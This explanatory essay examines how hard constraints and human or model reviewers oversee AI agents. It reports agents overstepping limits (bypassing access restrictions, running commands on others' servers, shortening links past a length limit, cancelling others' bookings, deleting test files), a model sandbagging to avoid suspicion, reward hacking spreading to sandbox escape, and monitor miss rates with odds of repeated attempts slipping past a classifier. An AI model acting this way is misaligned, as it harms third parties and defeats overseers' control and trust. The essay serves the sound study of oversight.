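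Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor that watches an agent at work as a kind of grader, so an agent trained this way may treat a reviewer's approval as another score to obtain. They cite a Claude Mythos system card, Anthropic's published account of the model's testing, which describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The invoice agent could split an odd payment into two ordinary ones to avoid the bookkeeper's questions. A ceiling on each payment would not stop that, but a ceiling on the day's total would limit the damage.

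*Physics of RL* offers a possible reason why such traits spread. Its simplified mathematical model of training predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose training consists of 100 rounds spread evenly over 50 kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind of task can become more common in only two of those rounds, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can do so in all 100. In the model, even a habit that starts out very rare can become dominant if the training is varied enough.

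Doing each task as intended also earns reward across many kinds of task. Tasks with faulty graders are dangerous because they reward the habit of satisfying the grader over that of doing the task as intended. The quality of the training tasks is therefore very important.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a direct test. The company trained a model on 80 real training environments (tasks with their graders) where models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems, and tampered with its own reward function. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, nor did several of Anthropic's public models.

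This is good evidence that loopholes in training can cause much worse behaviour elsewhere. The model's training was deliberately extreme, though, and Anthropic does not think cheating in training explains every incident. The result is still a problem for people who design constraints, because an agent like this would look for gaps in any rules that stood between it and a high score.

### What Claude did on real websites

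Most of the evidence so far comes from tests built to measure cheating. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes what Claude did on real websites during the company's own tests and everyday work. The agents were allowed to use the web, and their tasks were unrelated to hacking.

- **Submitting forms.** According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, Claude Haiku 4.5 told the Philadelphia police that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description in a murder case. Claude agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, none of which went any further.
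- **Getting restricted data.** Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- **Running commands.** Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on somebody else's server.
- **Shortening links.** The tool that fetches web pages limited the length of addresses. Claude used free services that turn a long address into a short one.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less serious than its earlier hacking incidents. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the findings, says most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task in the expected way, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

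The shortened links illustrate a specification gap. Every address that Claude gave the tool was within the length limit, but the links led to pages whose addresses exceeded it, so Claude did not literally break the boundary. A length limit restricts how much information an agent can put into an address, and the tool's developers had presumably not considered that another website could expand a short address into a longer one.

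Better constraints could have prevented all four kinds of action, but different people would have had to write them.

| Action | A limit that could have stopped it | Who could have set it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting forms | Let agents fill in forms, but hold each submission for approval | Anthropic, without knowing which forms agents would meet |
| Getting restricted data | Check for payment or a valid token on every request | The website's owner |
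| Running commands | Fix the flaw, or allow only approved websites | The website's owner, or Anthropic |
| Shortening links | Check the final address as well as the one the agent supplies | The tool's authors, if they had thought of link shorteners |

The form rule would have required the least foresight, but it would have interrupted a lot of harmless work, since people use forms to search, log in and book train tickets. Anthropic itself could hardly have written a precise rule for restricted data, because an agent's gate cannot detect which pages their owner meant to charge for. EconoTimes' *Claude’s Georgia Data Hub Query Returned Aggregate Counts, Anthropic Says* describes such a case, in which Claude obtained statistics from the state of Georgia that normally carry a fee. Claude did not reach the state's voter registration system.

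Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring measures worked. This much broader limit stops all four kinds of action, along with others nobody has thought of, but it also keeps the company from testing how agents behave on the live web.

Anthropic can't impose the same limit on customers, many of whom pay for agents that use the web. According to the Korean summary, Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. But customers give agents vague tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and classifiers as model-level safeguards.

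In August, Anthropic had already asked outside organisations that test its models' hacking abilities to make sure each challenge could be solved. It explained that agents often look for another route when the intended one is closed. Limits on an agent's actions don't show whether a task can be solved, so whoever sets the task has to check.

### Deleting data with permission

A coding agent usually needs permission to change files, which generally includes permission to delete them. Zhong and colleagues quote a developer who complained that an AI assistant, faced with failing tests, had "just casually deleted my test file". The developer could have made the file read-only in advance, but programmers often want an agent to update tests when the software changes. A gate that checks only the request to delete a file can't distinguish an outdated test from one that is merely inconvenient.

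*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed 0.8% of the time in one set of tests for destructive behaviour, compared with 25% for Claude Opus 4.5. In a harder set for Claude Code, testers wrote the start of the model's response. Mythos Preview then acted destructively 18 to 25% of the time, compared with 40 to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models were much safer, but even Mythos Preview often continued a destructive course of action once it had begun.

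A constraint can limit the harm from bad deletions without identifying them. Suppose the firm lets the invoice agent clear duplicate orders out of its records, and the agent deletes a genuine repeat order that looks like a duplicate. If the system keeps deleted records for 30 days in an archive the agent can't reach, the bookkeeper can restore the order. But somebody has to notice within 30 days that the order is missing. The archive also won't help if the agent overwrites an order with false details, unless the archive keeps old versions of records too.

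### How often it happens and who finds out

Incident reports can't provide a failure rate, because calculating one requires the number of times an agent could have caused a particular kind of harm as well as the number of times it did. Anthropic's October findings list cases but not the number of comparable tasks that went well.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a hacking test in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 35%. The model was also running without its usual safeguards against hacking, so the figure is weak evidence about how ordinary customers' agents behave.

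The security company Aikido tested an agent on a much more everyday task, a gym booking like the one CoSAI described. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026), the agent got around a seven-day booking limit in 9 of 10 runs, and in two of them it cancelled another member's reservation. The gym could have enforced the limit on its own server.

Searching old records can uncover incidents, but only long after they happen. In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, Сизов (2026) says that Anthropic found the October cases during a review that began in July, and argues that the company knew too little about what its agents were doing at the time.

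One of the more serious hacking incidents happened in January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's July search of its evaluation runs, which relied on AI, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff found that set, and the fourth incident, in August while gathering material for METR's outside investigation.

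Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious. People could not have read that many transcripts, so the search needed AI, but staff had found the missing set only because outsiders were coming to look. Most of the runs had probably given the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate.

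People can also find gaps before an agent uses them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the systems behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings, and allowed them back only after repairs. But people had to judge the automated monitors' warnings, and in some cases they dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm and the flawed environment stayed in training.

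## How well people review agents

The people at Anthropic who dismissed correct warnings had the power to keep the faulty environments out of training, and presumably they wanted to, but they misjudged the evidence. Review can fail for other reasons too. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively only under four conditions:

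- **Causal power.** The person can change what the system does or undo its effects. A broken stop button doesn't count.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough to recognise the risk and to know what would avert it.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on the right action and carry it out. Someone who can't keep their mind on a dull task fails this condition.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk and has no strong reason to look away.

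The bookkeeper has causal power over a payment only while the payment service holds the money. If the approval request shows a supplier and an amount but not where the account number came from, she lacks epistemic access. No hard constraint can make her read the request, and her attention may be gone by the 150th one. Her intentions may also shift from checking requests to approving them quickly if her boss judges her by how fast the invoices go out.

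### What approval rates can show

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked for the user's approval before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%.

This sounds careless, but it could be exactly right. Let *b* be the share of requests that a user ought to refuse, *m* the share of those that the user wrongly approves, and *f* the share of good requests that the user wrongly refuses. Then

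approval rate = (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) + *bm*

Nobody can tell how well people review from their approval rate without knowing which requests were bad. If one request in 100 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, and somebody who clicks "yes" without reading approves 100%, including every bad request. A user who approves 93% might be refusing too much.

Other usage data does suggest that many people have stopped reading the requests they approve. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Part of that gap may be a matter of taste, since a plan contains more to disagree with. A quarter of interactive sessions also start with permission checks switched off, which is harder to attribute to taste. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had given up on reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information, so a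 long run of approvals may reflect habit rather than trust.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The change may not be large, since The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes experienced users as giving the agent more freedom without intervening much more often. Interrupting prevents damage only if the user is watching and understands what the agent is doing in time.

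People should be able to give each approval request more attention when there are fewer of them. Claude Code's sandbox removed 84% of these requests, and data-flow rules can remove many more.

### Planting a dangerous command

To measure how well people review permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

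The reviewer in Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation caught 90% of bad requests. Anthropic's testers caught a far smaller share, but they had no projects of their own at stake and may have cared less than they would at work. Anthropic also ran the study while preparing to replace manual approval with an automated reviewer. But the commands in the study were obviously dangerous, and a real attacker would try to disguise them.

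People do no better when nobody asks them to approve anything. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé changed how the agent ranked job candidates. People noticed something odd 8.6% of the time when the only protection was a general disclaimer at the start, and 25% of the time when alerts interrupted their work and had to be acknowledged.

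People outside the software industry did much better in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions, taking about eight seconds per decision.

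The job was easier than a programmer's because the requests were in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were overreach. People probably also allowed some of the "missed" overreach on purpose. In this group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome.

Yan tested two ways of asking people less often, and neither improved on this. In one group, an AI model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven cases of overreach, and users approved 46% of them. In another group, users first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and when the agent then asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach.

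That last figure is partly a selection effect, because people who had chosen "never" weren't asked. But the group's rules and answers together still blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than asking people to approve every action did. Perhaps people relaxed because they thought their rules already protected them. Yan's data can't show whether this was the reason, and some people joined the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended.

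### What the reviewer sees

Some approval requests give even an attentive reviewer little information about what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

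Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it helps reviewers to have better information. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the individual invoice lines into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only if they know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

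Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
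| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the example, the reviewer would read in the summary that the attachment contains raw invoice lines and is about to go to the auditor, and would then decide whether that breaks the instructions. The summary's advantage over the log is uncertain, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all.

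Those facts take time to read. To answer 200 requests, the bookkeeper would need about 54 minutes with the short description and about an hour and 50 minutes with the summary. Even with the summary, she might approve a quarter of the unsafe requests. She might well approve more, because about half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, while she might see one unsafe request a month.

A person or a program also has to write the summary. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do this, and in a separate test it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor misses a violation, the reviewer gets a summary that leaves out the important part, which could be worse than no summary if she has learned to rely on it.

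### Confident and wrong

In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people each used a coding agent to complete six small programming tasks. On two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, test it and question the agent for as long as they liked.

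People found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Time spent on a task was a much better guide than confidence to whether they had resolved the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Some of the extra time would have gone into fixing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking for the defect.

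Skill also mattered. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and the six beginners resolved 17%, although both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task where the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the effect is real, a bookkeeper who catches a forged invoice will check the next one closely and may check the one after that no more carefully than usual.

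Better displays can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had guessed the price of a youth ticket, and only three of the participants noticed.

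In a later study, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable, so the researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The study had only twelve participants, too few to detect a small improvement, so the display may still improve accuracy somewhat.

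*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people who watched agents use manipulative websites got better results than agents working alone, often by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they had to follow the agent's written plan and its rapid clicks at the same time, so they paid less attention to the tricks on the page.

### How overseeing wears people down

These experiments lasted from minutes to a couple of hours. A bookkeeper who oversees an agent for three years may lose some of the knowledge she needs to oversee it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch for trouble and take over when the machine fails. But operators who rarely run the plant by hand forget how, and better automation makes this worse by giving them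 less practice. The trouble they have to handle is also harder than the routine work they no longer do.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that when people oversee AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". One cause they give is automation bias, which leads people to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People who delegate the work also have fewer occasions to look for evidence or think a case through, so those skills fade, and newcomers may never acquire them. The overseer also loses track of what the agent is doing, which makes it hard to step in halfway. For example, if an invoice agent matches all the orders, the bookkeeper may forget which supplier always rounds up.

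They also describe a possible feedback loop, which would be a form of reward hacking with the human reviewer as the faulty grader. Tired users approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success and train the next model on them, the agent's output will become more so, and later users will have even less reason to look closely.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Decades of research on automation support Bainbridge's irony, but Mitchell and colleagues present an argument without an experiment of their own, and much of the evidence they cite comes from chatbots, essay writing and older kinds of automation. The feedback loop is still a prediction, because none of the studies above followed the same overseers for months to see whether they got worse.

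One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned which search results to trust. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a long plan that is already under way. The coding study partly supports both views. Participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how well they had done earlier. So people may well improve when they find out what they missed. But participants who had used agents a lot before the study did no better than the rest, perhaps because nobody gives them that feedback in ordinary work.

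### Oversight as a legal duty

A law that requires human review may do less than it appears to if people are often poor reviewers. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made this argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggested otherwise.

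Green's larger complaint is that such policies legitimise flawed systems. Suppose an agency wants to use an algorithm that makes serious mistakes in benefit decisions. It has an official sign off on each decision and tells critics that a human is in charge. The algorithm still makes the same mistakes, but the agency can defend it more easily, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Before such a system goes into use, Green wants the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review both.

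This is a reason not to treat a reviewer as proof of safety, and it would apply equally to a firm that has its bookkeeper sign off on 200 payments a day. It doesn't show that reviewers are useless. Sterz and colleagues call the research mixed because operators have caught real errors in automated systems, but people have also overruled systems that were right.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, overseers must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and override, reverse or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these requirements mostly concern causal power and epistemic access. The article doesn't specify how many errors an overseer has to catch, and an overseer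 who is aware of automation bias may still rely too much on the system's output.

These duties don't apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the delayed obligations. The deadline for standalone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the deadline is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). An agent that only pays a firm's suppliers probably falls outside the high-risk category.

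### A model as the reviewer

A firm can also have another AI model review an agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, ordinary rules let through actions that can't do much harm, such as reading a file, and a classifier checks the rest. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first is a quick filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it more carefully and may allow it.

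The classifier sees what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do, but not the agent's explanations, so an agent can't persuade it by calling a deletion harmless, as it might persuade a human reviewer. The classifier also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, so most hidden instructions don't reach it.

The quick filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also let more bad actions through. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases came from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so they exclude any that nobody noticed.

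In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

Auto mode did much better than people on the planted commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, and didn't get worse as sessions went on. The testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked. They stopped only 6 of the 116 it missed, or about 5%, so a distracted person added almost nothing as a second check. A careful expert with time to investigate might add much more, but the study didn't test one.

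Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

Like other model-level safeguards, auto mode is not a hard constraint. The software can force every risky call through the classifier, but the classifier is a model that some command might fool. If an agent tries one dangerous action after another, and each has an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds within three attempts is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Claude Code limits repeated attempts by stopping to ask a person after three blocks in a row, a limit that a payment ceiling does not need.

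The classifier does the same job as a human reviewer at the same point, but it isn't human review either. It can use only what is in the session, so it would approve payment for the broken goods unless somebody had typed in what the supplier said on the phone. Its mistakes are also less varied than people's. Different bookkeepers overlook different things, but a command that the classifier wrongly approves in one firm may get through in every firm that uses it.

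Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team users in August 2026, but it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. It notes that by using auto mode, someone who carefully checks every action would be replacing their own judgement with a classifier that sometimes makes mistakes. Few users seem to check that carefully, given the 13.6% figure, and those who leave auto mode on all day will get less practice at checking.

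## What human review does besides catching errors

A firm can fairly compare Claude Code's classifier with a human reviewer by counting the dangerous commands each one stops, but that count leaves out much of what a bookkeeper does. Suppose a supplier sends a correct invoice for 5,200 euros and the payment service blocks the payment because it exceeds the ceiling. Even with a better classifier, someone would have to decide whether to make an exception, tell the supplier why the money is late, and consider raising the ceiling.

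### Why organisations keep a person involved

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that lawmakers often add a person to automated decisions without working out what the person is for. They distinguish nine roles. A person may correct the system's results, take over when it breaks down, or slow it down. A person may also give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of those it affects, or take responsibility. The remaining roles are helping users deal with the software, keeping a job that would otherwise disappear, and showing that somebody has done something about the risk.

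The powers a human reviewer needs depend on the reviewer's role. A reviewer who is only there to take the blame needs none. One who explains decisions has to understand them but needn't be able to change them, and one who corrects errors must be able to change the result.

Crootof and colleagues focus on people who take part in a single decision, so their list leaves out revising the rules for later ones. It also has no separate role for authorising actions. If we add these two, drop job protection, help with software and keeping up appearances, and regroup the rest, we get seven functions: catching errors, judging unforeseen cases, authorising actions, revising rules, answering for outcomes, hearing objections, and slowing things down. Giving reasons becomes part of answering for outcomes, and protecting dignity becomes part of hearing objections. Protecting jobs may be a good aim, but people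 often defend it as a way to prevent errors, and better software might prevent more of them.

### Competence and standing

Some of these functions depend only on competence. If a program finds more forged invoices than the bookkeeper does, the firm loses nothing by using the program instead.

Others depend on standing, a position that entitles someone to act. An outside accountant may be a better judge of the 5,200-euro payment than the bookkeeper but can't approve it, because nobody at the firm has given her that authority. Likewise, an AI model doesn't gain standing by getting better at accounting.

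People can give a model some standing. The owner could let it approve exceptions up to 6,000 euros, and the payment service would then carry them out. A model's lack of standing is therefore not a permanent barrier to automation, but somebody with authority has to decide to share that authority.

A reviewer's competence and accountability are often hard to separate. The Social Science Research Council's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026) reports that Washington state passed a law requiring a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. A medical licence is evidence of competence, which software might match, but it also makes the physician answerable to a professional body that can revoke it.

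### Catching errors and judging unforeseen cases

A constraint can catch any error that somebody has described precisely, such as a payment above a set limit. Catching other errors takes competence, which human reviewers don't always have. Michigan used a system called MIDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. It sent people questionnaires, often to mailboxes they didn't check, and if they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit later found 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, and that 44% were still wrong when a person had reviewed the case. Human review may have helped, but Michigan needed better software far more than it needed human review.

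Some errors show up only across many decisions. If the invoice agent struggles with handwritten invoices, which come mostly from small tradespeople, it might pay those tradespeople later than large companies, even though no single payment is wrong. A program can compare payment times once somebody asks it to, but somebody also has to decide whether the difference is unfair.

Unforeseen cases are harder. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a medical treatment, assuming that patients can have blood transfusions. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions would adjust the estimate. The bookkeeper does the same when she remembers the phone call about the broken goods.

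Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, connects this kind of judgement with individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide individual justice. A fixed rule certainly can't, because it treats two cases alike if the facts it uses are the same.

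The argument is weaker against current AI models, which can read a supplier's whole letter, ask a follow-up question and consider a fact that no form had a box for. Anyone who objects that the model still generalises from its training data has to explain what people do differently, since bookkeepers also generalise from experience.

Binns also identifies two problems with relying on people. The first is that individual justice has to coexist with consistency, and people may apply their judgement unevenly. The bookkeeper might excuse a missing order number for a supplier she likes but not for a stranger. The second is that if only some cases reach her, the other suppliers get no individual assessment.

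### Authorising actions and revising rules

A policy gate can apply a permission thousands of times, but somebody has to grant it first. The owner could write an exception allowing up to 6,000 euros for suppliers with a year of correct invoices. That would cover the 5,200-euro invoice but not the next one, for 6,100 euros.

A person can also have the final say and still have little control over the result. Suppose cash is short and the agent asks the bookkeeper which of two suppliers to pay late. She picks one, but the agent didn't mention a third option, which was to offer a customer a small discount for paying early. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Towards Selection as Power*, call the agent's influence over such a choice "selection power". An agent can exercise it by leaving options out or describing them unevenly, even if every option it presents complies with the rules.

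In the proposed remedy, a system outside the agent generates the options, and taking no action is always a possible outcome. In simulated financial decisions, this design stopped the agent from fully determining the result, although the choices still clustered around some options. So an architectural constraint can protect a person's authority in cases where it can't replace that authority.

Changing the rules also takes the kind of authority that Hart's secondary rules assign. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* uses the term "human-in-command" for arrangements in which people determine a system's high-level functioning. Software can make some changes by itself, such as raising the payment ceiling each January in line with prices. But the formula for that increase is also a rule, and someone has to replace it if it stops making sense.

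Automation can also make it harder to notice that a rule needs changing. Crootof (2019) warns in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* that turning law and judicial decisions into code could make the law slower to evolve. Something similar can happen in a firm. A bookkeeper who repeatedly had to turn down the same sensible request would probably complain to the owner, whereas the payment service would just keep refusing it. A report of frequent refusals would help if somebody with the power to act on it reads it.

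### Meaningful human control

People who worry about autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control" over them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions for it:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, it would behave differently.
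- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

One example of a failure of tracking is a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It did well, but only because most of the wolves had snow behind them. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The invoice agent fails in a similar way, since it pays for goods even if they arrive broken.

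The firm could fix this by having warehouse staff record damage in a system that the gate checks. No one would have to approve each payment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept solutions like this. They suggest that self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists could stay under control if the two had separate lanes.

On their account, a person can be in the loop and still have very little control, as when someone presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. Designers and lawmakers can have a great deal of control without being there when the system acts. Control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may be fully in control of it.

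Tracing can fail even if everyone means well, because there may be nobody who both understands a weakness and feels responsible for it. The gate's programmers may know that it doesn't check deliveries but assume the bookkeeper does. The bookkeeper may know she is responsible for payments but assume the gate checks deliveries.

A constraint can meet much of the requirement for tracking, but tracing requires a person by definition, which can't prove that people are indispensable. The practical reason to include a person is that someone who expects to answer for a harm has a motive to prevent it.

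### Answering for outcomes

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) mainly proposes that people set an agent's limits and priorities before it acts. It also distinguishes answering for a harm from taking the blame for it. In the paper's example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles her email and declines meetings. Each refusal looks reasonable, but together they cut a student off from supervision.

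The student can demand an explanation from the head of the group. She may argue that the refusals were right, or admit that they were wrong but say that she couldn't reasonably have foreseen the problem. Blame becomes an issue only if she has no good answer. But she owes an answer even if she did everything right and can't reconstruct the agent's reasoning, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions.

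Other philosophers would hold her less responsible. In their view, which Baum and colleagues reject, people answer only for harms that reflect their own judgement, so someone who set up the agent faultlessly would have nothing to answer for. I think the stricter view suits AI agents better, because otherwise the student might have nobody to ask.

Software can supply much of the material for an answer, such as a log of what the agent did and which rules applied. An AI model could even write the explanation. But neither the software nor the model has any obligation to the student or can compensate her.

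#### When organisations answer

An organisation can take responsibility for an automated decision without blaming any individual reviewer. Michigan, for example, reversed about 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million. If the invoice agent fails to pay for goods that a supplier delivered, the firm still owes the money, whether or not a person approved the decision.

This shows that an organisation can pay compensation without a human in the loop, which is a good reply to anyone who says that responsibility requires one. For now, though, an organisation relies on people to investigate what happened, explain it and decide to put it right. Those people need access to the records and the power to reverse decisions, but they don't need to have approved the original action.

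Several parties can also be answerable at once. Baum and colleagues argue that the software company's share of responsibility doesn't reduce the user's. They don't extend their account to cases where an institution is in charge of the agent.

#### Misplaced blame

Naming a person as responsible can make things worse if that person has no real control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people may wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had little control over an automated system. That person becomes a "moral crumple zone" who protects the system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

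Crootof and colleagues describe a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on the destroyer USS John McCain. The ship had a new navigation system that was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed some safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering from one station to another without realising it. The display showed which station had control, but in such small type that neither helmsman noticed.

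The Navy charged the captain with homicide. As far as anyone knows, nobody who developed or installed the system faced consequences, and the Navy later committed almost half a billion dollars to a modified version.

The bookkeeper could end up in the same position if she has to approve payments without seeing the delivery records. Crootof and colleagues say a person can fairly be held responsible for a decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. A firm that can't provide these should stop calling her the person responsible.

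### Hearing objections

When the payment service refuses an invoice, it can show the supplier which rule applied, accept a missing document and process the invoice again. This would resolve many complaints faster than a phone call. But a supplier who thinks the rule is unreasonable needs to reach someone who can change it or make an exception.

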